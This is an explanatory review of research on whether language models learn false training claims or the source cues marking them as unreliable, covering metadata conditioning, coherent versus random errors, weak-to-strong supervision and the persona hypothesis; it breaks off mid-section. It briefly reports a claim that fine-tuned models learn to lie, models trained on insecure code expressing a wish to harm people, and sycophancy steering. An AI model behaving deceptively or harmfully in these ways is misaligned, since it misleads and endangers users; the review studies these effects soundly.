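# Do language models learn both wrong training data and the signs that it is unreliable?

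## What is the difference between learning a wrong answer and learning where it came from?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people are often wrong. Much of that text also contains signs of how reliable it is, such as the name of a website, a careless style, or a correction underneath. A model that trains on a mistake can learn the mistake, the signs around it, or both. The difference shows later, when someone asks the model a question without mentioning a source.

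Suppose most posts on an internet forum say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, while nearly all articles in an online encyclopedia correctly say Canberra. A developer trains a model on both, with the site's name at the top of every text. If the model then answers Sydney to a user who never mentioned the forum, it has learned a wrong answer. If it answers Sydney only when the forum's name is at the top, it has learned something true about the forum. During further training, it may also learn less from new forum posts about another country than from new encyclopedia articles.

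A language model has to learn all of this from one task, predicting text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the tokens before it, which are called the context. During training, the model produces these probabilities for a real text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. The loss measures how far the predictions fell short. No step checks whether the text is correct. Training on a forum post raises the probability of "Sydney" after the words of that post, and training on an encyclopedia article raises the probability of "Canberra" after the words of that article. Standard training gives the two texts the same weight, as Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in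 *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*.

Pretraining is the long first round of training, over a very large collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume that such a collection contains errors and half-truths. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, where an experimenter can easily plant a false claim and observe what happens to it. In either kind of training, the forum's name can appear beside a claim and affect what the parameters retain. When the model is later asked a question, the name can also appear in the context and influence the answer without changing any parameters. A model can show one of these effects without the other.

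### Three kinds of learning

Content learning means that the model becomes more likely to state the false claim, or to make the error, whatever the context. A model may already have leaned towards Sydney before it trained on the forum, so measuring what the posts added requires comparing it with the same model before that training, or with an otherwise identical model that never trained on the forum.

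A source cue is anything in or around a text that indicates how reliable it is: a name, a web domain, a style, a tag or a warning. A notice that the whole document is false counts as a cue, even if a given model doesn't use it. Source-conditioned answering means giving the wrong answer when the cue is present and the right one when it is absent. For example, a model might name Sydney as Australia's capital when asked what the forum would reply, but Canberra otherwise. For many purposes this is not a fault, since a good predictor of forum posts has to reproduce what people post there.

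In source-conditioned learning, later training on a text changes the model's general answers less if a cue marks the text as unreliable. General answers are answers to questions that show neither the text nor its cue. The cue affects how far the model internalises the text, which means treating its content as true when answering later questions. The term "internalise" comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, a model has internalised the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" if it sends a traveller who wants to see the tower to Rome rather than to Paris.

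The three can occur together. Suppose that before training the model gave Sydney a probability of 5% under any source's name or none, and that afterwards it gives Sydney 90% under the forum's name, 10% under the encyclopedia's and 50% with no name. Content learning has occurred, because the error has spread to every context, but the cue still changes the probability greatly. The three can also occur separately. A model could imitate the forum perfectly, answer Sydney only under the forum's name, and still internalise the forum's next false claim as fully as anything in the encyclopedia.

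### A test that tells them apart

To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to ask the same question with the cue, without it, and with the opposite cue. The experimenter then has to train the model again, on new claims from each source about subjects that were not in its earlier training, and ask about those claims without naming a source. The table shows the results that each kind of learning would produce if it occurred alone.

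| What the model has learned | Forum named | No site named | Encyclopedia named | New claims, no site named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content learning | Sydney more often than before | Sydney more often than before | Sydney more often than before | Internalises both sites' claims equally |
| Source-conditioned answering | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | Internalises both sites' claims equally |
| Source-conditioned learning | As before training | As before training | As before training | Internalises the encyclopedia's claims more |

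The question that names no site matters most to ordinary users, who seldom name a source, so the comparison should include it along with the questions that name each site. A model can answer perfectly when a question names either site and still be wrong half the time when the question names neither.

Gao and colleagues report something close to the three-way comparison on real web text. They pretrained a model of 1.6 billion parameters with each document's web domain at the top, but left the domains out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no domain in the prompt, 60.9% with factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the domain of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. The gap between 4chan and no domain is small enough to be noise in a sample of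 1,000 questions, though the 4chan domain lowered the score on all four tests they tried and the trivia domain raised it on all four. The domain in the prompt therefore changes the model's answers, but these scores measure general accuracy and don't show whether the model learned any particular false claim from a web page.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues supply the design for the second round of training. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about the aliases, together with "definitions" stating which alias stood for whom. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two invented sources. Definitions with one string always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions of both kinds, without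 any questions and answers about the new aliases, and tested it on those aliases without showing either string. The model relied more on the new definitions from the source that had been right before.

The training loss did not reveal this. It was almost identical for the two sorts of definition because the model had learned to predict both texts about equally well. A model can learn to reproduce a text without treating it as true, and only the later questions test whether it treats the text as true.

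### What an ideal predictor would do

To see how much of this to expect from next-token training, we can first work out what a perfect predictor would do with the forum and the encyclopedia. Such a predictor reproduces exactly the frequencies in its training data. Kalai and colleagues note that a real model would need a prohibitive amount of data to do this, so what follows is reasoning about an ideal predictor, not a measurement.

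Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the same idealisation to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their account the predictor works out which hidden "concept" probably lies behind the prompt, and averages over the possibilities. If the hidden thing is the source of the text, the formula becomes:

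P(answer | question, cue) = Σₛ P(s | cue) × P(answer | question, s)

The probability of the answer given the cue is a sum over sources. Each source s contributes the probability that the text comes from s given the cue, multiplied by the probability that s gives the answer.

Suppose the two sites supply equal numbers of texts. Encyclopedia articles are right 90% of the time and forum posts 10% of the time, and everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. If the forum's name is given, the first factor is 1 for the forum and 0 for the encyclopedia, so the predictor gives Canberra a probability of 10%. If the encyclopedia's name is given, the probability is 90%. If no name is given, the predictor uses each site's overall share of the texts, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

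A cue can also be only partial evidence of the source. If the question contains a misspelling that is three times as common on the forum as in the encyclopedia, the forum's probability rises to 75% and Canberra's falls to 30%. The wording of a question is therefore part of the cue, even if the person asking didn't intend it to be.

The source doesn't need a label either. Andreas demonstrates this with what he calls an incoherent encyclopedia. A third of its authors hold one set of beliefs, a third hold a different set, and the rest accept everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 short, unsigned documents, each by a single author, and trained a small neural network to predict them. When he sampled new documents from the network, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. The samples contradicted one another,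 as the training documents had, but each mostly kept to one author's beliefs. Andreas could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. This is a toy example with sharply defined types of author, but it shows that contradictory training data need not produce one muddled opinion.

### When a cue is worth learning

Whether training favours learning a cue depends on how much the cue lowers the loss. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, restates the standard result that minimising the usual training loss is the same as minimising the length of a code for the text, so the loss can be measured in bits. If the predictor gave an answer probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits.

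A predictor that ignores the site's name does best by giving Canberra and Sydney 50% each, since each appears half the time. Its loss is then 1 bit per answer. A predictor that uses the name gives 90% to the site's usual answer. Its loss is 0.152 bits in nine texts out of ten and 3.32 bits in the tenth, an average of 0.469. Using the name therefore reduces the loss by 0.531 bits per answer, or more than half.

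If the forum supplies only 10% of the texts, Canberra is the answer in 82% of all texts, and the average loss without the source's name is 0.680 bits. With the name it is still 0.469, so the name reduces the loss by 0.211 bits. Most of this reduction comes from the forum posts, where the name lowers the loss by an average of 1.79 bits per post, compared with 0.04 per encyclopedia article. Training therefore provides a weaker overall incentive to represent an unreliable source separately when that source is rare, even though each of its posts is harder to predict without the name.

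If every text carries the same cue, learning to use the cue doesn't reduce the loss. For example, someone might fine-tune a model only on forum posts, each labelled with the forum's name. A model that learns to answer Sydney everywhere has exactly the same loss on those posts as one that answers Sydney only under that name, so the data doesn't favour either. Which one results depends on what the model learned earlier and on how the training algorithm happens to generalise. For the data to favour the model that uses the cue, it must also include texts without the cue that give a different answer. These can be unlabelled texts with the right answer and need not come from another named source.

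Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained a small network on equations in invented arithmetic, each preceded by a token naming its source. Each operator had one right interpretation and one wrong one. Good sources used the right interpretation 80 to 100% of the time, and bad sources used it 0 to 20% of the time. When sources were consistently good or bad across operators, the network gave the right answer a higher probability if the named source was more reliable, even for an operator that the source had never used in training. A small network can evidently learn to use a source's reliability when sources differ sharply and are explicitly labelled. Joshi and colleagues concede that a model reading ordinary text must usually infer the source.

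Ordinary pretraining offers weaker contrasts, and a label can be too coarse to capture them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares web addresses, quality scores and labels for topic and format, and finds that only addresses lowered prediction error from the start of training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores and topic labels also speed up training if they are fine-grained. The formula predicts roughly this, because a coarse label groups many different sources together. Both comparisons measure the speed of learning in general, and neither tracks false claims.

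### Questions without a source

When a question carries no cue, the formula predicts a blend of the sources' answers, weighted by how much text each source contributed. If the forum wrote half the texts, the probability of Canberra is 50%, and if it wrote a tenth, the probability is 82%. In the second case, a program that always prints the most likely answer would reply Canberra every time, and the forum would seem to have had no influence, although repeated sampling would produce Sydney in 18% of replies.

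Training with labels does not by itself improve a model's predictions when the labels are missing. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages, using a tag to show which rules had generated each text. The tag lowered the loss only when it was also available at test time. Given five tokens to continue and no tag, a model trained without tags produced a grammatical text 81% of the time, while one trained with the full tags on half its texts never did. With 25 tokens, the rates were 82% and 83%. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the second model was bad at inferring the rules from short prompts because the tags had made this unnecessary in training. Gao and colleagues trained a model on real text with a web domain on every document. When tested without domains, it scored 28.8%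 on a set of hard science questions, against 42.7% for a model trained without them. An ideal predictor would blend its predictions across the possible labels when the label is missing, but neither label-trained model did this smoothly.

The formula applies less directly to source-conditioned learning, because it describes a finished predictor rather than the effect of one more text. To apply it, suppose that a new question has two candidate answers, initially equally likely, and that each text is right or wrong independently at its site's usual rate. The predictor reads one new text that gives one of the answers, then predicts the answer to the same question with no site named. If the encyclopedia supplies 90% of all texts, the predictor assigns the new text's answer a probability of 76% if the text came from the encyclopedia and 24% if it came from the forum. If the two sites are equally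 common, both probabilities are 50%, because unmarked text is then as likely to repeat the forum's errors as the encyclopedia's facts.

So even a perfect predictor does not automatically learn less from a source that is usually wrong, but it does when the rest of the text agrees with the better source. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) set up this condition in *Taken out of context* with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of fictitious chatbots, and unsigned descriptions matched one outlet more often than the other. For chatbots that had no unsigned description, the fine-tuned model repeated the better outlet's version 98% of the time when that outlet was always right, 92% when it was right three times in four, and 60% when the two were equally reliable. The 92% result is much closer to always choosing the better outlet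 than to choosing it 75% of the time.

The sums above also depend on everyone who is wrong giving the same wrong answer. If the forum's users split their wrong answers among Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and a dozen other towns, each one would be rarer and harder to predict, and Canberra could be the most likely answer in the blend even if most posts were wrong.

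## Which wrong answers do models learn to reproduce?

In experiments, language models seem to reproduce coherent errors more readily than random ones, though the cleanest evidence comes from small models and invented mathematics. Coherent errors come from applying one false rule consistently, as a pupil does who always forgets to carry when adding. Random errors can't be predicted from the question, like the answers of a pupil who guesses.

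### Training on contradictory solutions

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, with no label to tell them apart. The problems covered multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and every solution was a short derivation in English. In one version of the training data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. For example, the right way to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x ends with 2x + 15, and a random error might change the last line to 2x + 11. In another version, all the wrong solutions to each type of problem followed the same false rule. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the wrong answer to this problem is always 2x + 5. Right and wrong solutions were equally common in both versions, so a model could not learn to favour either from frequency alone.

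Researchers usually test for a preference for right solutions by comparing the probability of the right solution with that of a single wrong one. This exaggerates the preference when a problem has several possible wrong solutions. Suppose a model gives the right solution a probability of 50%, matching its frequency in training, and divides the rest equally among twelve wrong ones because it can't predict which will appear. Each wrong solution gets about 4%. The right one then wins every comparison by a wide margin, even though the wrong ones together are just as probable.

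Krestnikov therefore compares the right solution with every wrong one that the error generator could have written:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ))

A model that reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%, whether it has memorised the one wrong solution it saw or spreads the same total probability over all possible wrong solutions. Only a score above 50% indicates a preference for the right solution.

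In a model with 86 million parameters, the right solution's share was 59.0% against random errors, 9 points above 50%. Against only the error that appeared in training, the share would have been 77.6%, and the right solution beat that error in 87.4% of pairs. These two comparisons with a single error inflate the preference to 28 and 37 points above 50%. A second collection of problems, in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, gave a share of 59.4%, almost the same as the 59.0% in the first.

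Models of the same size showed no preference for the right solution over coherent errors, and the right solution's share was 48.8%. This is slightly below 50% mostly because the false rules produce slightly shorter solutions, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When the two solutions were equally long, the share was 49.3%.

Results from smaller models are harder to interpret because very small models also give probability to wrong solutions they have never seen. Against random errors, the share fell to 44.1% at 26 million parameters and 18.6% at 3.5 million, but this may not reflect a strong preference for mistakes. On a related set of problems with no errors, where a perfect score would be 100%, the 3.5M model scored 64.1% and the 86M model 99.7%. On the second collection of problems, models preferred right solutions from 12 million parameters upwards. Of the four original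 sizes, only 86M showed this preference on both collections.

### Errors that the model can predict

Krestnikov originally used compression to explain why a model would favour right solutions when wrong ones are just as common. One true rule covers all the right solutions, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one, which takes a longer code. If this explanation is right, a model should favour the truth more strongly over a complicated false rule than over a simple one.

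The revised paper withdraws two experiments that had seemed to confirm this. In one, Krestnikov used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the right solution's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model had only divided the same amount of error between two answers. The other experiment used a single false rule but increased the number of constants it stored from 1 to 64. The pairwise figure rose again, while the right solution's share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3% in the 86M model.

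Krestnikov also withdraws the claim that coherent errors push the right answer below chance, which was an effect of length, and the claim that the preference for truth exists at every model size. The paper still presents compression as a motivation but has no measurement to support it.

Whether the model can predict the specific error does seem to matter. In a further experiment, the wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus one of ten fixed offsets. For some models, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the offset, a pattern that a model can learn. Other models saw wrong answers drawn at random. Krestnikov scored both groups against the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem, using new problems and larger models.

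| Wrong answers in training | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Several errors, with a learnable pattern | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The figures are the right answer's share of the probability, and their ordering is the same at every size. The share was 48 to 49% when the pattern depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn. No model learned the pattern when it depended on all the numbers in the problem, and the share returned to about 55%.

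The 43 to 45% doesn't establish that the models prefer falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still gets 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern selects. Its share falls below half when all answers are counted because the model also gives probability to the other wrong ones, possibly just because it is less sure of its arithmetic. The random and patterned training sets also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally competent to begin with.

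Krestnikov can't explain one exception. The simplest rule in the experiment with stored constants corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the derivation correct. It is a coherent error by any ordinary definition, yet the right answer beat it 55.6% of the time at 86M parameters and 62.6% at 3.5M. So consistency alone does not guarantee that an error will do as well as the right answer.

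### How common the error is

When coherent errors outnumber right solutions, the model usually prefers the errors. With 40% right solutions and 60% coherent errors, a 3.5M model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and with 20% right solutions it did so in 90%. The pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one false solution, so the errors aren't split among several alternatives. An ideal predictor would prefer the false solution in every pair once it became more common than the right one.

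Adding more random errors also lowers the right solution's share, but by less than if the model simply copied frequencies. With two random errors for every right solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the right solution a 33.3% share, while the 86M model gave it 44.9%. With four errors for every right solution, the shares are 20% and 36.1%.

Krestnikov had the models write solutions to 500 test problems, always choosing the most probable next character. At 86M, the models trained with random errors solved 52.8% and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. The gap was widest in factoring, at 70.4% against 38.3%. None of the models got any multi-step arithmetic right. Part of the 17-point gap presumably arises because scattered errors split the probability among many wrong answers, so a right answer can be the most probable one even with less than half the probability.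 This splitting distorts the pairwise test, but it helps a person using the model, who sees one answer rather than a distribution.

These results all come from computer-generated mathematical problems, because calculating the corrected share requires a list of every possible error. Krestnikov also compared consistent and random errors in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Consistent substitutions, such as replacing France with Japan throughout, left the models with no preference for the true version, as in mathematics. Random substitutions allow too many false versions to score fairly. The runs above a billion parameters were short, with at most two repetitions. An older model design with about 413 million parameters showed hardly any preference for truth, even against random errors. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models.

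### False answers in fine-tuning

Those models were trained from scratch, so wrong solutions competed only with the right solutions in the same data. A pretrained model already answers many questions correctly, so fine-tuning it on false answers tests whether the new errors can displace what it learned earlier.

In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, an early study now mostly of historical interest, Cho (2024) assembled about 20,000 questions on school science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each question, ChatGPT wrote an explanation of the right answer and another defending a wrong answer. Cho fine-tuned LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2, two 13-billion-parameter models that Meta released in 2023, on versions of this dataset in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the answers were false, then ran 16 standard tests on the resulting models.

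LLaMA 2's average score fell from 57.0% when none of the training answers were false to 51.1% when three quarters were false and 45.7% when all were. The size of the drop varied widely between tests. The score hardly changed on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination, it fell from 57.5% to 49.3% with three quarters false and to 19.7% with all false.

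The collapse may have come so late because Cho picked each false answer at random from the wrong options, which split the errors among them. When 75% of the answers to four-option questions are false, each wrong option appears a quarter of the time, as often as the right one. Below that share, the right option is the most common single answer. At 100%, the right option never appears, so the model can learn to avoid it and apply that rule to other questions. Cho did not test this explanation, but it fits the figures.

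Cho goes further and claims that the models learn to lie, giving false answers "even though they know the correct answer". One piece of evidence is a score of 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model needs some information about which option is right to score below chance by picking wrong options. Cho also shows three easy questions that the fully corrupted model got wrong, with invented reasons. In one, it placed human beings on the Sun because the Sun is the largest object in the solar system.

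This is weak evidence of lying. Answers in an unusable format would also push a score below 25%, and Cho doesn't report how many there were. LLaMA 1 scored 26.5% after the same training, about the same as guessing. Three examples of wrong answers don't show that the same model would answer correctly under other circumstances, and the experiment didn't cover the model's internal state or its answers to other prompts.

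Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on the correct answers. Most scores recovered a good deal, but not to the level of a model trained on correct answers from the start.

A more recent experiment found much fuller recovery by a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on solutions to school mathematics problems. They used a program to insert six kinds of error that they had seen the model make itself. Their 361 datasets varied in the kind of error, its position, how many solutions contained it, and whether the derivation, the final answer or both were wrong. After fine-tuning on correct solutions, the model solved an average of 43.6% of problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 13.8% when every solution was corrupt and almost none after training on the worst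 dataset.

Misra and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. Accuracy returned to about 60% whatever the earlier data had contained, and no model finished more than 1.8 points below the one that had started with correct solutions. So the damage in this case was not lasting, but the right methods may not have survived the corrupt fine-tuning intact. The model could have relearned them during the reinforcement learning, which was long and used the right answers to thousands of problems. Cho found only a partial recovery, but with another model, broader tests and ordinary fine-tuning, so the two results don't directly conflict.

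### Copying a weaker model's mistakes

Deliberate falsehoods are an extreme case. In practice, wrong training answers are often accidental mistakes by a person or a model, mostly on harder questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this situation with models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old. They fine-tuned a small model on right answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels to see whether this "student" would copy the mistakes of its "supervisor".

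Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but not all, and were more accurate than their supervisors in almost every setting. Burns and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student reaches when trained on correct labels. A student that copied every error would close none of the gap. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of it. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually closed about a tenth.

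Agreement between the two models also reveals copying. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the test questions and the student gives the same answer on 80%. They can agree on a right answer at most 70% of the time, so they share a mistake on at least 10% of the questions. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in many cases. They also found that when the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy on the true answers often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. The students apparently learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later.

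Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often, even though they have more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting another model's errors when the data is limited. In initial experiments with artificial errors, the students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. Krestnikov found something similar for random and patterned errors in a very different setting. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%.

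A student model can correct its supervisor only if it has another source of right answers, which here was pretraining. Burns and colleagues warn that the pretraining data already included human-level work on these tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. They also warn that a large model may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because it was trained on so much human writing.

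Later work mostly supports the idea that the student contributes its own knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the set-up with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 tasks, and attributes the gains to differences in what the student and the supervisor know. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) argues from theory that the student's gain grows with its disagreement with the supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves for simple models that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its supervisor and take the hard ones from its own pretraining.

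### Wrong answers with useful reasoning

Errors in training data sometimes help, although in all the cases so far they did harm or at best did less harm than expected. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter model write step-by-step solutions, or reasoning traces, and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the traces with right answers, the traces with wrong answers, or correct solutions written by people.

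On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a two-billion-parameter model reached 29% accuracy after training on the human solutions, 38% with right traces and 40% with wrong ones. On harder competition problems the figures were 17%, 23% and 19%. The comparison with human solutions is weak evidence about the effect of correctness, because the traces also differ from human writing in style. Training on the large model's paraphrases of the human solutions was enough to raise accuracy on the competition problems from 17% to 20%. It is fairer to compare right and wrong traces from the same model. By that comparison, correctness helped on the competition problems and made no clear difference on GSM8K. It had a much larger effect in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number from given numbers, where right traces brought the model to 36% and wrong ones to 16%.

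Even that 16% needs explaining, since no trace in the set had solved its puzzle. The training loss covers every token of a solution, and the final answer is only a few of them. Training on a trace that breaks a problem into sensible steps but makes one multiplication error still raises the probability of the sensible steps. In this experiment, "wrong" describes a trace's final answer better than its reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong traces from the large model and judged that six had only minor faults. They also judged that four of ten traces with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

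They checked this by having the large model write traces that were bad throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. The model being trained scored 23% on the competition problems when all its traces were right. Replacing a quarter of them with bad ones lowered the score to 18%, replacing half lowered it to 14%, three quarters to 12%, and all of them to 8%. The same model had scored 12% before any fine-tuning, with no examples in the prompt, so training only on consistently bad reasoning made it reason worse.

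Other researchers have found the same benefit from training on traces whose only known fault is the final answer. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 50 wrong solutions improved a model's reasoning about as much as 50 right ones. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 22,222 right traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Models trained only on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on right ones, averaged over mathematics tests.

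Yu and colleagues also tested content learning directly, by giving the models the same problems they had seen solved incorrectly in training. A four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for its counterpart trained on right traces. If the model had absorbed the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen. It had evidently learned a way of working through problems, which led it to the right answer on some that its training data got wrong.

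This seems to conflict with the experiment by Misra and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on corrupt solutions did severe damage even though many of them contained only one altered step and its consequences. The most likely reason is that their program put the same kind of mistake in the same place in every solution it altered, either the first equation or the last, so a model could learn to go wrong there even if it couldn't predict the exact wrong number. The mistakes a model makes when it tries to solve a problem vary much more. The experiments also used different models and amounts of data, so this explanation is a guess. A test would be to fine-tune copies of one pretrained model separately on traces with scattered mistakes and traces with a regular mistake, keeping the number of wrong steps equal.

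## Do models know which sources are unreliable?

Most text isn't labeled with its source, so a model has to infer from the writing what kind of author produced it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that pretrained models do this by grouping authors who write alike, an idea they call the persona hypothesis.

It addresses a puzzle about TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. The questions invite false answers common on the internet, such as that blood type affects personality. Models of the time often gave those answers, and larger models were generally less truthful, though a later study found that truthfulness improved again beyond a certain size. A program that predicts internet text could be expected to repeat popular errors. But other researchers had found that they could use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text,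 to tell true statements from false ones. Nobody had labelled the training data as true or false, so it was unclear how the model had learned the difference.

Joshi and colleagues answer that authors who are usually right have other things in common, perhaps a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call a group of similar authors a persona. The model infers from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is speaking and continues the text accordingly. No author is right about everything, so without these shared features a model could not connect a health agency that is right about vaccines with a newspaper that is right about elections.

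### Evidence for a truthful persona

If a model infers the persona from the question, its activations should show whether its answer will be truthful before it starts answering. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early chatbot based on LLaMA, and trained a simple classifier to predict from its activations for each question whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, reached about 65%. The classifier did no better than guessing when it was given only the activations for the instruction that preceded every question.

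The effect is modest. Accuracy peaked at about 70%, and always predicting a false answer would have been right roughly 60% of the time, since Alpaca got most of the questions wrong. The classifier may also have detected that a question was hard or contained a false assumption, rather than detecting a persona. It beat guessing in five of the six largest topic categories, so it wasn't relying on topic alone, but questions on the same topic can still differ in difficulty.

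Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. In a copy trained on false answers, it fell to 10%. An automatic judge produced these figures. Human judges gave lower scores but ranked the models the same way, with 32% before fine-tuning, 58% after training on truthful answers and 7% after training on false ones. Practice at answering questions does not explain the gain, because fine-tuning on the same amount of data from two ordinary question sets gave shares of 24% and 38%.

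The copy fine-tuned on false answers could not have learned the falsehoods it was tested on from that data. It had probably learned them in pretraining, and fine-tuning made it more likely to state them. According to the persona account, fine-tuning changed which kind of author the model imitates when no source is named.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could also improve just by learning to say no. In their test on 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. So there is better evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new questions than that truthfulness does.

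Researchers can't strip real text of the features that truthful authors share and then retrain the model, but they can do this with invented arithmetic. The small network had learned to expect right answers from a reliable source even for an operator that the source had never used, but the sources in its training data were consistently reliable or unreliable. Joshi and colleagues also trained a network on sources that each used the right rule for some operators and the wrong rule for others.

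The mixed data still contained right answers for every operator, but the network's predictions showed no clear pattern when a source used an operator for the first time. The network even predicted wrong answers for the most reliable source in the test, probably because the most similar source in the training data used the false rule for that operator. Training on right answers was therefore not enough for the network to learn which sources give them.

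When the sources were consistent, the network also seems to have computed both answers before giving one. Classifiers trained on its activations just before the answer recovered the true answer in 92 to 100% of cases and the false one in 79 to 96%, whichever source was named, compared with 24 to 48% for the answers to an unrelated operation. If large models work the same way, fine-tuning could make them more truthful by changing which of these answers they give, without teaching them new facts. However, this network has only four layers, and its true and false rules were about equally hard to apply, which is often not the case with real facts and errors.

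### The assistant as a persona

Chatbots usually answer questions rather than continue someone else's article, and developers train them to answer in a particular manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the persona idea to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Marks and colleagues say the idea is not new and that they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains.

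The account predicts that training on any example, including a wrong one, will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also start to express a wish to harm people, and why models trained to use old-fashioned names for birds state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. The training examples contain nothing like these later answers, but they do provide evidence about who might be speaking.

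Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from models' internal activations. Researchers have found patterns of activation that appear when a model processes text by sarcastic or sycophantic people. When they strengthen such a pattern while the chatbot is answering, the chatbot becomes sarcastic or sycophantic. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that patterns for four character traits were present in OLMo-3, an open model, after only 0.22% of pretraining, and that researchers could still use them to steer the finished chatbot.

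This makes it more plausible that models retain representations of kinds of people from pretraining. It is less direct evidence about factual reliability, which differs from character. The account is also rather flexible, since one can usually think of a character who would have behaved as the model did. The experiments by Joshi and colleagues test a narrower claim and could have produced evidence against it.

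### How models rank sources in a prompt

Naming sources in the prompt is a simpler way to find out what a model has learned about sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, then asked about that detail. They compared the probability of each answer with and without sources for the tables. The entities and the sources were both invented, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about either.

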